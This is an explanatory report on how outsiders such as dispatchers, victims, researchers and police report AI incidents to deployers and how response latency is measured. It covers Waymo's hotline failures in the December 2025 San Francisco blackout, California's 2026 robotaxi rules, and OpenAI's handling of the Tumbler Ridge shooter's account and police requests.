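# How outsiders report AI incidents to the companies responsible, and how fast those companies act

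## Who reports AI incidents, and how response time is measured

AI incident reporting means telling a company or a public authority that an AI system has caused or nearly caused harm. The first person to notice is often outside the company, such as a police dispatcher, a security researcher, or someone whose photograph an image generator has altered. This report covers how these people reach the company and how long it takes to act once they do.

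### Incidents, flaws and deployers

An incident is an event in which an AI system in use harms someone or something, or nearly does. The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, use roughly this definition. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) cites Uber's self-driving cars running red lights as an example of a near miss. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report problems with AI, uses the word only for events that have already done damage or broken a policy. The wider definition suits a study of delay better, although near misses are awkward to include because they have no moment at which the harm began.

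A flaw is a property of a system that can lead to harm, even if it hasn't yet. A chatbot that would give a child a dangerous diet plan has a flaw even if no child has asked for one. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break the system's security, for example by reading another customer's conversations. Software companies have long experience handling vulnerability reports, and Longpre and colleagues judge that AI flaw reporting is decades behind.

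The deployer is the company or person that runs the system, and is not always the developer that built it. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined the 962 incidents in the database in March 2025 and found that the same organisation had developed and deployed the system in almost 45% of them. In another 9.4%, the database named neither a developer nor a deployer. Most of those incidents involved deepfakes, and the victims had no obvious company to complain to.

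A channel is any route a report can take to the deployer, such as a telephone line, an inbox, a web form, a button inside the product, a legal request, or a regulator who passes the matter on. In its EU transparency report for 2024, OpenAI listed flagging tools in ChatGPT and in its store of customised chatbots, as well as a public web form.

### Five kinds of reporter

Emergency services and police tend to learn early what is happening to people and can judge how urgent it is, but they cannot inspect the system itself. A dispatcher may hear that a driverless car has stopped across a junction without knowing whether the fault affects one car or the whole fleet, and may not have a phone number for anyone who can move it.

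Victims who have never used the product know what has happened to them and sometimes who did it. But they have no account, so they have no button to press and no conversation log to attach. They are a large group. Richards and colleagues counted members of the public, people who came to harm while walking down a street or visiting a hospital, in 39% of the database's incidents, against 35% for users of the product. (An incident can fall under both headings.)

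Users have a log of the conversation and often a button for reporting it. But each user sees only their own conversations, so they cannot tell whether an odd reply is isolated or comes from a change the company has just rolled out to everyone.

Researchers can usually reproduce a flaw and describe it precisely, but they have trouble finding where to report it. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations. They found that many researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting routes, and that developers often keep two or three addresses for different kinds of report.

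Other companies may have the best technical evidence in their server logs, and may employ security staff who can read it. But they may not know whose model was involved, and their lawyers may hesitate to send logs to a competitor.

Even careful reporters can leave out details the deployer needs for triage, which means sorting reports by urgency and sending each to someone who can act on it. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the person accessed it (such as through a website or another company's product), and where, because laws differ by place. Most of the 12 reporting systems in the study asked only for the model's name or left the other details to an open text box. A report can therefore arrive within minutes but still require days of correspondence before an engineer can reproduce the problem.

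### The stages of a response

From the first damage to the last letter, a complete response has eight points in time:

1. Harm begins.
2. An outsider notices.
3. The report reaches the deployer.
4. The deployer acknowledges it, meaning that a first reply confirms receipt.
5. Someone with authority decides what to do.
6. The deployer contains the harm: it stops further damage, for instance by suspending an account or switching off a feature.
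7. The deployer fixes the cause.
8. The deployer tells the reporter what it did.

"Response time" can mean the gap between almost any two events in an incident. In an invented case, a chatbot begins giving out a woman's home address at 9:00 on a Monday. She finds out at 11:00, and her complaint reaches the company at noon. The company sends an automatic reply at 12:01. At noon on Wednesday, a manager reads the complaint and decides to block the answer, and the block takes effect at 13:00. Engineers remove the cause at noon the following Monday, but the company sends her nothing after the automatic reply.

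The company took one minute to acknowledge the report, 48 hours to decide, 49 hours to contain the harm and seven days to fix the cause. By the woman's count, her address was exposed for 52 hours. All of these figures are correct, so the company could publicize whichever one suits it. The one-minute acknowledgment was an automatic email, so it doesn't indicate how quickly the company contained the harm.

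Response latency, a more exact term than response time, is the time from delivery of an outside report to a specified step by the deployer. Regulators have begun to measure it this way. In *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), the European Commission set out the forms that online services use to report under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on illegal content. For orders from national authorities, a service must report the median time to confirm receipt and the median time to carry out the order, both measured from delivery. An automatic confirmation within the hour may count as zero. For notices, which are reports of illegal content from ordinary people, the form has a column for the time to action but none for the time to acknowledgement.

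Measuring response time from the delivery of a report leaves out whatever happened earlier, often because the date is unknown. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families. It remains unclear when the faulty components entered the process. It is also hard to say when the harm ended, because many children went into foster care.

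Containment also needs care, because a company can stop one instance of a harm and leave the system unchanged. The steps OpenAI listed include closing a user's account, disabling the link to a shared conversation, blocking a single search result and barring a customised chatbot from its store. *Deployment corrections* (2023), a framework for handling dangerous behaviour in advanced models after release, likewise includes blocklists of particular users. It excludes open-source models such as Llama 2 because a developer largely cannot enforce such restrictions on them, so there may be nobody to carry out the sixth stage for those models.

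Even large platforms with legal departments and years of practice do the last stage badly. EU law requires them to promptly tell anyone who sends a notice what they decided and how to contest it. The consultancy KPMG compared the independent audits of such platforms for 2024/2025 and found that auditors gave negative opinions on this duty more often than on any other, in 43% of reports.

### Why an average of the answered reports misleads

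Suppose a company receives ten reports. It answers six of them, after 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 days, and at day 60 the other four are still unanswered. The mean response time for the answered reports is 3.3 days and the median is 2.5, but these figures make the company look faster than it is because they leave out the four unanswered reports. Counting all ten, the company took five days to answer half, and 40% are still open.

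A company can also lower its mean response time by ignoring reports. If this company had also ignored the report it answered in eight days, its mean would have fallen to 2.4 days. If it had instead answered the four outstanding reports on day 60, its mean would have risen to 26 days.

Survival analysis, a set of statistical methods that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, was developed for this problem. It treats an open report as a partial observation, since an answer may still come but did not come in the first 60 days. For each day on which an answer arrived, the method calculates what share of the reports open until then remained open afterwards. Multiplying the shares up to each day gives a curve of the proportion of reports still open. In the example, the curve drops to 80% on day 1, 70% on day 2, 60% on day 3, 50% on day 5 and 40% on day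 8, and stays there until day 60.

With ten reports of the same age, simple counting gives the same result. The method is useful when the reports are of different ages. It counts a four-day-old unanswered report as waiting for those four days, then drops it from the calculation without treating it as either answered or ignored. This works only if new reports resemble old ones. If the company has recently slowed down, the curve will make it look faster than it now is.

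Real figures can be far more lopsided than the invented ones. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), describes a September 2025 test in which researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and got ChatGPT to produce harmful material about self-harm, suicide and eating disorders. The next day they reported the 20 worst replies individually through OpenAI's web form. OpenAI answered one report after seven days, without saying which one, and had not answered the other 19 after two weeks. Its average response time was therefore a week if only answered reports are counted, even though 95% of the reports were still open at the end of the test.

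CCDH is a campaign group and tested one account on one day, so the 95% figure is not a reliable estimate of OpenAI's general rate. The researchers could see only whether OpenAI replied, not whether anyone there read the reports or changed anything.

The EU's official forms permit the same kind of omission. The time to action runs from when a service receives a notice to when the measure takes effect, and under the European Commission's instructions the service may leave out every notice on which it decided not to act. This is defensible because a rejected notice has no action to time, but it means the median excludes complaints that took, say, two months to reject.

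### What the public can see

Evidence about response times is scattered. Court filings often give exact dates, and litigation can force a company to release records it would not otherwise publish, though a complaint gives only one side's account. Executives and officials speak on the record at hearings, but only about what they are asked. A company's post-mortem, the account it publishes after a failure, can draw on internal timestamps, but the company chooses the point from which it measures its response time. Policy documents show what a company promises, not how fast it acts. Audits like CCDH's come closest to measurement because the auditor submits the report and times the response, but the auditor can't see what the company does internally.

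Sean McGregor began the work behind the AI Incident Database in late 2018, modeling it on aviation, where investigators record failures so that the whole industry can learn from them. The database has no investigators of its own, and its editors rely mainly on news articles, almost all in English. Richards and colleagues warn that the result is not a representative sample of AI harms. Surprising or controversial events are more likely to be included than dull ones. The number of articles in the database about an incident is also a poor guide to public interest. One prolific contributor told Richards and colleagues about stopping the search for articles when new ones no longer added anything, or when time ran out.

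*Introducing AI Incident Responses* (Schwartz, 2022) announced a form on which companies could submit their own accounts of incidents to the AI Incident Database. According to the database's *Defining an “AI Incident Response”*, a typical response covers what happened, why, and what the company has done or will do about it. It need not include the date on which anyone first told the company. Few companies have submitted responses. Richards and colleagues found that only 5.8% of new incidents since the form was announced have a response attached, and that 97% of the articles editors had tagged as responses did not meet the database's definition. Many recorded the reactions of victims, campaigners or legislators, and only five were official statements that a company had volunteered.

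McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, attributes companies' silence about incidents to liability. A company that catalogues incidents creates a record of harms that a plaintiff's lawyer can demand in court. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about two thousand other cases were waiting on the outcome. McGregor adds that many companies do collect user complaints and bug reports but avoid calling them "incidents". These companies therefore probably have the timestamps needed to measure response time.

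As of December 2026, no deployer appears to publish a full record of when each outside report arrived and when the company acknowledged it, contained the harm and fixed the cause. The closest is OpenAI's annual EU filing under the Digital Services Act, which gives median times in hours for notices about content. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives counts, including 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in the first half of 2026, but no times.

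OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the median time reported for a broad category, such as the protection of minors, is the median of its subcategories' medians, not weighted by the number of notices. If one subcategory had 1,000 notices and a median of 90 hours, and two others had ten notices each and medians of one and two hours, the category's figure would be two hours, even though almost all the notices were in the first subcategory. OpenAI received no orders from national authorities to act on content in 2025, so it had no acknowledgement times to report.

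These figures will soon come out more often. *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* reports that the Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, which brings additional duties by January 2027. Services in that class report every six months instead of once a year, on the same forms.

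## San Francisco's emergency services and Waymo in the December 2025 blackout

San Francisco's emergency dispatchers have a dedicated phone number for Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet. During a large power cut on 20 December 2025, they called it 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo said the power cut, which stopped its cars, also left its staff too busy to answer promptly.

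### The blackout

A fire at a substation in the Mission district cut power to roughly 30% of the city and knocked out traffic lights. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, that just over 800 of the company's cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the blackout, reports that the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout. But the software sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution that dated from the company's early days. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

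The system kept up with requests for the first few hours. As evening came, more cars requested help and the assistants fell behind, so some cars waited at junctions for an answer with their hazard lights blinking. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for legislators, reports 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, including repeat stops by some cars.

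SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. SFCTA also reports at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car manually.

### How the city tried to reach the company

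Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, described the calls at a hearing of the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, on 2 March 2026. She said that trouble with the cars began almost as soon as the power went out, and that her staff waited on hold for long periods. She gave an exact wait for only one of the 31 calls, 53 minutes, which may well have been the longest. Nobody outside Waymo and the city can therefore work out a typical wait.

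While they waited, city crews moved some of the cars themselves. Carroll said they moved many, but SFCTA's summary confirms only that first responders handled at least two removals directly. Carroll objected that a crew acting as roadside assistance for a taxi company is unavailable to help someone whose life is in danger.

Mayor Daniel Lurie, who was in the emergency department's offices that evening, then reached Waymo another way, by texting its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana. The San Francisco Chronicle obtained the messages, and Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reprints the newspaper's report. Together, the messages and the report give the best timeline of the evening.

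| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4:00 p.m. | Waymo's press office tells the Chronicle that the cars are still in service |
| 5:46 p.m. | Lurie texts that a car is blocking a fire engine on the 900 block of Grant Avenue |
| 6:00 p.m. | Waymo pauses its service |
| Before 7:00 p.m. | The locations Lurie reported are clear, according to Mawakana's later text |
| 8:24 p.m. | Mawakana tells Lurie that all locations are clear |

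Waymo paused its service 14 minutes after the mayor's first text, but the text may not have been the reason. The company told the supervisors that it stopped after the utility's estimates for restoring power proved too optimistic. Lurie said that he phoned Mawakana to ask for the cars to come off the road immediately and that Waymo complied, but the messages do not show when he called.

The time Waymo took to tell Lurie what had happened is clearer. Mawakana answered his early messages with a thumbs-up emoji, so he knew she had received them but not whether anyone was moving the car. If her account is right, the reported obstructions were gone within 74 minutes of his first text, but Lurie waited two hours and 38 minutes to hear this. Mawakana apologised for the delay. Even then, he had to ask whether the service had stopped completely.

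Carroll said the mayor reached Waymo's leadership "pretty immediately", so this informal channel was faster than the official one. It was still a poor substitute, because it relied on a mayor who was also managing the rest of the blackout. Lurie sent five texts in three hours, on an evening with 1,593 stops. A dispatcher in a smaller town probably wouldn't have a chief executive's number. Lurie said afterwards that the city needed a direct line to the company and that Waymo should have made contact before the city complained.

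### What Waymo said and changed

Waymo was slow to explain itself in public. Waymo representative Jack Stoddard acknowledged at a California Public Utilities Commission conference on 9 January 2026 that cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that Stoddard declined to say how many cars had stalled or when, citing trade secrets. A judge reprimanded the company for withholding the number of stoppages, and the supervisors had that number by March.

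Waymo was more forthcoming at the March hearing. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response programme, accepted full responsibility for the communication failures and called the delay unacceptable. He said the company had not paused its service sooner because it wanted passengers already in cars to reach their destinations. According to SFCTA, Waymo also said that a surge of requests from its cars had slowed its responses to calls on the first-responder hotline.

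Waymo has since given its cars more information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross junctions with less delay when the traffic lights are out. It told the supervisors that it had also increased training for its hotline staff and set up a form of triage for operational problems. It would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote operators it had per car, or when it would have more capacity.

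The software change should reduce requests in the next blackout. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, similarly told the Chronicle that the cars could have cleared the jams if they had not had to wait for human confirmation. But the confirmation was a safety measure, and a fix for dark traffic lights may do little when something else stops the fleet, so a hotline still needs enough staff to answer it in an emergency the engineers did not foresee.

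### Why a hotline fails when people need it most

Calls to a robotaxi hotline usually concern unrelated events, such as one car blocking a driveway in the morning and another stopping beside a fire engine in the afternoon. In a blackout, the calls share a cause, because every car runs the same software and meets the same problem within a few hours. The cars request help at about the same time, and dispatchers call about the ones that have not received it. Callers who give up may call again, adding to the queue.

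The Erlang C formula, which the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang published in 1917 for telephone exchanges, shows how sharply waits can rise. The numbers below are illustrative and are not Waymo's staffing. The formula uses these symbols:

- *N* is the number of operators, here 5.
- *λ* is the average number of calls arriving per hour.
- *μ* is the number of calls one operator can finish per hour. At six minutes a call, *μ* is 10.
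- *a* = *λ*/*μ* is the workload, meaning the average number of operators the calls would keep busy.
- *P* is the probability that a caller has to wait.
- *W* is the mean wait in hours, counting callers who get through at once as zero.
- *t* is a target time in hours, here 30 seconds, or 1/120.
- *F* is the share of calls answered within *t*.

*S* and *X* are intermediate quantities that keep the formula readable. An exclamation mark after a number means multiplying all the whole numbers from 1 up to that number, so 5! is 120. The constant *e* is about 2.718.

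*S* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*^(*N*−1)/(*N*−1)!

*X* = (*a*^*N*/*N*!) × *N*/(*N* − *a*)

*P* = *X*/(*S* + *X*)

*W* = *P*/(*Nμ* − *λ*)

*F* = 1 − *P* × *e*^(−(*Nμ* − *λ*)*t*)

At 30 calls an hour, *a* is 3, *S* is 16.375 and *X* is 5.0625, so *P* is about 0.236 and roughly one caller in four has to wait. The five operators can finish 50 calls an hour, 20 more than arrive, so the mean wait is 0.236 / 20 = 0.0118 hours, or about 42 seconds. About 80% of callers get an answer within 30 seconds.

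| Calls per hour | Callers who wait | Mean wait | Answered within 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24% | 42 seconds | 80% |
| 40 | 55% | 3.3 minutes | 49% |
| 45 | 76% | 9.1 minutes | 27% |
| 48 | 90% | 27 minutes | 11% |

Between the first row and the last, calls rise by 60% but the mean wait rises about 38-fold, because spare capacity, *Nμ* − *λ*, falls from 20 calls an hour to two. With so little slack, a few long calls or a small burst of new ones creates a backlog that takes operators hours to clear.

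When more than 50 calls arrive an hour, the operators can't keep up and the queue keeps growing. At 60 calls an hour, it grows by ten callers every hour, so after three hours about 30 people are waiting and the next caller will wait about 36 minutes.

The formula assumes that calls arrive independently at a steady average rate, that their lengths follow a particular random distribution, and that nobody hangs up. A real blackout breaks all of these assumptions. The 27 minutes is also a long-run average, so most callers would wait less than that in a single evening that began with an empty queue.

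Small increases in staff also have a large effect on waits. At 48 calls an hour, a sixth operator cuts the mean wait from 27 minutes to 2.6 minutes, and an eighth brings it down to 16 seconds. On a normal day with 30 calls an hour, though, eight operators would be idle more than 60% of the time, so a company that plans for average demand will see the extra staff as waste.

Five operators with no other work could easily have handled the city's 31 calls over an evening. Most of the load came from the cars. Waymo has not said whether the same people handled both, but if they did, a call from an ambulance crew would have competed with requests from hundreds of cars for confirmation that they could cross the road. A separate team for first responders, or a rule that their calls go first, would help even without more staff.

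### The rules California adopted in April 2026

San Francisco could not order Waymo to do either, because the state regulates robotaxis. The state legislature had passed Assembly Bill 1777 (AB 1777) in 2024 in response to complaints from the city's public safety officials. The law requires a dedicated emergency line, gives emergency officials a way to order cars out of an area, and lets police send companies notices of traffic violations. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finished the detailed regulations on 28 April 2026. The hotline requirement, including the 30-second limit, took effect on 1 July 2026, more than six months after the blackout.

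The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets these deadlines, all from 1 July 2026:

| What the company must do | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the emergency telephone line | 30 seconds | A first responder calls |
| Answer the voice link in a car | 30 seconds | A first responder asks for help |
| Order its fleet to leave or avoid an emergency zone | 2 minutes | The company receives an electronic message |
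| Forward a police notice to the DMV | 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as a priority | The company receives the notice |

The telephone rule applies to driverless vehicles under 10,001 pounds, which includes ordinary robotaxis. A member of the remote operations staff who knows the car's situation must answer within 30 seconds. Staff must also be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs, but the rule sets no deadline for moving it.

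That limit makes it hard to plan staffing around average call volume. In the illustrative call centre, answering 99% of calls within 30 seconds would take eight operators at 30 calls an hour and 11 at 48. The regulation requires a dedicated line but does not clearly require dedicated staff to answer it. If the same staff also handle requests from the cars, another surge could cause the same delay.

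When an official sends an emergency geofencing message, an electronic instruction that marks an area on the map as off limits, the company has two minutes to pass the order to its fleet. Cars already inside must leave, but the regulation does not say how quickly, and a stalled car may be unable to move. The two-minute rule therefore does not guarantee that the area will be cleared quickly. Local officials also need to arrange access to the system in advance, because a company has 30 business days to send them the technical details after they ask to start using it.

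The 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines apply only to police notices. An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance, giving the time, place, licence plate and alleged violation. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car with its registration papers or hands it to a company representative, and the company must then forward it to the DMV. If there was no stop, the officer has 72 hours to send copies to the company and the DMV.

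The Assembly committee pointed out some gaps in this arrangement. After a traffic stop, the police have no duty to send the DMV their own copy, so the regulator depends on the company to report itself. Nor does a notice carry a set penalty. A human driver who collects enough tickets pays fines and eventually loses the licence, but nobody has said how many notices a robotaxi company can receive before something happens. (The committee's paper gives 1 January 2026 as the start date for the notices, but the adopted regulation says 1 July.)

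### Enforcement and industry objections

Under its 2018 rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, which made it reluctant to act. When cars from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, blocked emergency responders in August 2023, the DMV negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. The DMV can now limit the number of cars, their hours, and the places or weather in which they drive, or it can require a person on board. If it finds an "imminent hazard", it can impose such a restriction immediately. The company may then ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

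Breaking the telephone rule is also grounds for suspension, normally after 30 days' written notice, but the DMV would first have to learn of the violation. Companies certify in their permit applications that they have the required line and staff, and their regular reports don't cover whether they comply. The DMV can demand information after a credible complaint from an agency or a member of the public. Dispatchers can therefore complain to the DMV when the telephone line fails, but that would not free a blocked ambulance the same evening.

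The new quarterly reports on immobilised cars have a similar weakness, because they count a stop only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. The blackout produced 1,593 stops and 63 known retrievals, so most of the stops would probably not have appeared in these reports. For the stops that count, companies must now report how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. According to the committee's paper, the DMV used to learn of these incidents only from social media and news reports.

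The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* answers objections to the department's drafts. Some commenters said the definition of the emergency zones required more than AB 1777 did. The DMV agreed and adopted the law's wording, which requires a company to "issue direction to its fleet". Others objected to individual permits for remote assistants, who advise a car but do not drive it. The DMV dropped the permits, partly because turnover among these staff is high, but kept requirements for training and a driving licence.

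The DMV also limited the duty to help with a manual override to cars that have one, because companies building cars without steering wheels or pedals doubted that their staff could let an emergency official move them. The industry opposed expanding reports of each time the self-driving mode switched off, since many of these switch-offs were routine. The DMV replaced those reports with reports on system failures and immobilised cars.

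The requirement for a two-way voice device could also be challenged in court. Inside Global Tech, a legal commentary site, argues that federal law may override it because vehicle design is potentially a matter for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). That argument concerns equipment in the car and would not obviously affect how fast a company must answer its telephone.

### After the rules took effect

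The next large failure came on 4 July 2026, three days after the hotline rule began. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after the fireworks in San Francisco's Presidio, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some ran out of power and needed towing, though the station reported no injuries. December's software update, which dealt with dark traffic lights, would not have helped much with crowds and flat batteries.

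A week later the fire department described its reporting system in ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). Its officers had written 31 internal reports about driverless cars over several years. The December calls also numbered 31, but this is a coincidence. A deputy chief collects the reports and takes them to the companies. Firefighters facing a blocked road can also scan a QR code on a Waymo car to report it. Mariano Elias of the fire department said this works "at times". He also described fire engines nose to nose with a Waymo that had detected the siren and stopped in response.

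Supervisor Connie Chan proposed charging companies when their cars impede an emergency response. Lurie asked the state for tighter standards during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). At the federal level, NHTSA told the industry to stop blocking first responders and to make changes by the end of July, according to NewsRadio 630 WLAP's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026). Bay Area congressman Kevin Mullin introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which would set national standards, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

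For Fleet Week in October, the city kept Waymo away from much of the waterfront and banned pick-ups and drop-offs in nearby streets (Barmann, 2026, *Tuesday Morning Topline*). Setting the zone in advance avoids the hotline problem, but only for planned events.

As of December 2026, neither Waymo nor the DMV appears to have published hotline answer times or a count of police notices. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Waymo now answers dispatchers' calls within 30 seconds, either in normal conditions or during a crisis.

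The DMV has shown that it will use its power to act quickly. On 17 November it ordered Waymo off California's freeways, citing an imminent hazard. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the company linked the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Waymo then suspended freeway driving across the United States, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). It had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, three of them outside California.

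## Police and OpenAI before and after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the same person shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Unlike San Francisco's dispatchers, who knew about the stalled Waymo cars but couldn't get through to the company, the police did not know about this warning sign.

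Canadian ministers then got OpenAI to promise a direct contact with the police. But OpenAI described it as a way to pass on its own warnings, and police who urgently need something from OpenAI appear to have the same web portal as before.

### How police get data from a chatbot company

Police can send a company a preservation request to keep it from deleting records, but the request doesn't let them see the data. For that they normally need legal process, such as a subpoena or a search warrant, which compels the company to hand the data over. In an emergency, police can ask for data without involving a court. US law lets a company disclose it voluntarily if the company believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, but the company can refuse.

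Under OpenAI's (2026) procedure, in force since 1 January, all such requests go through an online portal called Kodex. In the United States, a subpoena or court order is enough for account information such as a name or email address, but OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent for conversations. Records may be deleted unless the police ask OpenAI to preserve them. After a valid preservation request, OpenAI keeps the data for 90 days, and for another 90 if the police ask again.

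An officer who makes an emergency request must describe the danger, explain why there is no time to obtain legal process, and show how the data would help prevent the harm. OpenAI then decides case by case. Its policy doesn't give a phone number or set a deadline for OpenAI to respond. OpenAI normally tells users before it discloses their data, but it may withhold the notice if it could put someone in danger.

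Police outside the United States can also make emergency requests. For other requests, OpenAI's US company, which serves most users, may accept a foreign order directly if the order would bind a company in the country that issued it and disclosure is consistent with US law and human rights norms. Otherwise, the police force must ask its own government to approach the US government, usually under a mutual legal assistance treaty, so that US authorities can obtain the data through their own courts. This can take months. OpenAI's Irish company serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and police outside Ireland generally have to go through Irish legal process in the same way for their data.

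Anthropic uses the same categories of request and also notifies users in most cases. It encourages agencies to seek data directly from its customers where possible, which makes sense for business customers but is of little use if the customer is the suspect.

### How often the companies hand over data

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish half-yearly counts of requests for data. In the table, "43 of 57" means the company received 57 requests and disclosed data for 43 of them. The 2024 figures are from an earlier OpenAI report, and the 2026 figures are from OpenAI's transparency page, which does not show how many requests led to disclosure. The counts leave out US national security orders.

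| Company and period | Account information | Conversations | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 43 of 57 | 10 of 13 | 1 of 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 146 of 224 | 62 of 75 | 1 of 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 received | 146 received | 28 received |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 7 of 20 | 2 of 2 | None received |

OpenAI disclosed conversations in response to 83% of the legal demands for them in late 2025, but it disclosed data in response to only one of the ten emergency requests. It does not explain why it disclosed nothing in the other nine cases. The officer may have left out a required detail, the person may have had no account, or OpenAI may have decided that nobody was in immediate danger. Ten cases are too few to show that OpenAI has a policy of refusing emergency requests, but they show that police can't count on getting data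 this way.

Neither company publishes response times, so readers of these reports can't tell whether OpenAI granted an emergency request in ten minutes or after two days, when it might be too late to save anyone.

### The account OpenAI banned in June 2025

None of these procedures could have helped before the shooting, because the police had no reason to ask. OpenAI had found the account itself. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canadian ministers that an automated system detected the account and that human reviewers then considered whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not see "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

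The Wall Street Journal reported on 20 February that OpenAI employees had considered alerting the authorities about the shooter's account, according to iNFOnews.ca's *OpenAI contacted RCMP about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account after attack* (the RCMP is the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, Canada's national force). OpenAI confirmed the next day that it had considered a referral, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*.

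OpenAI and the people suing it disagree about who decided not to call the police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports on 30 complaints filed in September by students, teachers and others present at the shooting. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat to real people and recommended calling the RCMP, but that the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, which handles public relations, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and denied that public relations played any part. In the statement Bond quotes, Kwon does not address whether the investigators recommended a call.

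The user got around the ban by opening a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but O'Leary wrote that the company found this account only after the shooter's name became public. It then gave the account to the police. Lawyers for the families claim that OpenAI tells people how to resume using the service after banning them for dangerous behaviour, according to The Standard's *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting*.

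### Contacting the RCMP after the shooting

OpenAI happened to be meeting the British Columbia government that week about regulation and a possible office in the province. Premier David Eby gave most of the dates below, as reported in iNFOnews.ca's *Eby says it looks like OpenAI could have prevented ‘horrific’ Tumbler Ridge*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February, about 1:30 p.m. | OpenAI meets the province's AI minister, shortly before police announce an active shooter | Eby |
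| 11 February | Police name the shooter. A couple of hours later, OpenAI meets Eby's principal secretary and does not mention the account | Eby |
| 12 February | OpenAI asks the principal secretary how to contact the RCMP | Eby |
| 20 February | The RCMP confirms that OpenAI contacted it after the shooting | RCMP |
| 26 February | OpenAI discloses the second account to ministers | OpenAI |

The people at the meeting on 11 February may not have known about the account, and one day is little time to match a name to one user among hundreds of millions. But OpenAI then needed help from a politician's aide to contact the police. According to Global News, the province forwarded the request to its director of policing, who put the company in touch with the force. If OpenAI had decided in June to report an urgent threat in Canada, it might have had to look for a police contact in the same way.

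Eby said the time frame made him angry. CJDC-TV reports that he later gave OpenAI some credit for going to the police and not covering up what it knew, but called its earlier decision a "colossal, horrific mistake".

The police also began asking for data themselves. Eby (2026) announced in February that they were seeking orders to preserve evidence held by AI and social media companies. The emergency route was probably no use by then, since the shooter was dead and there was no further attack to prevent.

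### Whether police can use the direct contact too

Ministers summoned OpenAI's safety staff to Ottawa on 24 February. In her letter two days later, O'Leary promised "direct points of contact" with Canadian police so that OpenAI could provide information quickly "in cases where we make a law enforcement referral". That wording covers information going from OpenAI to the police. The contacts would fix the problem of 12 February, when the company did not know whom to call.

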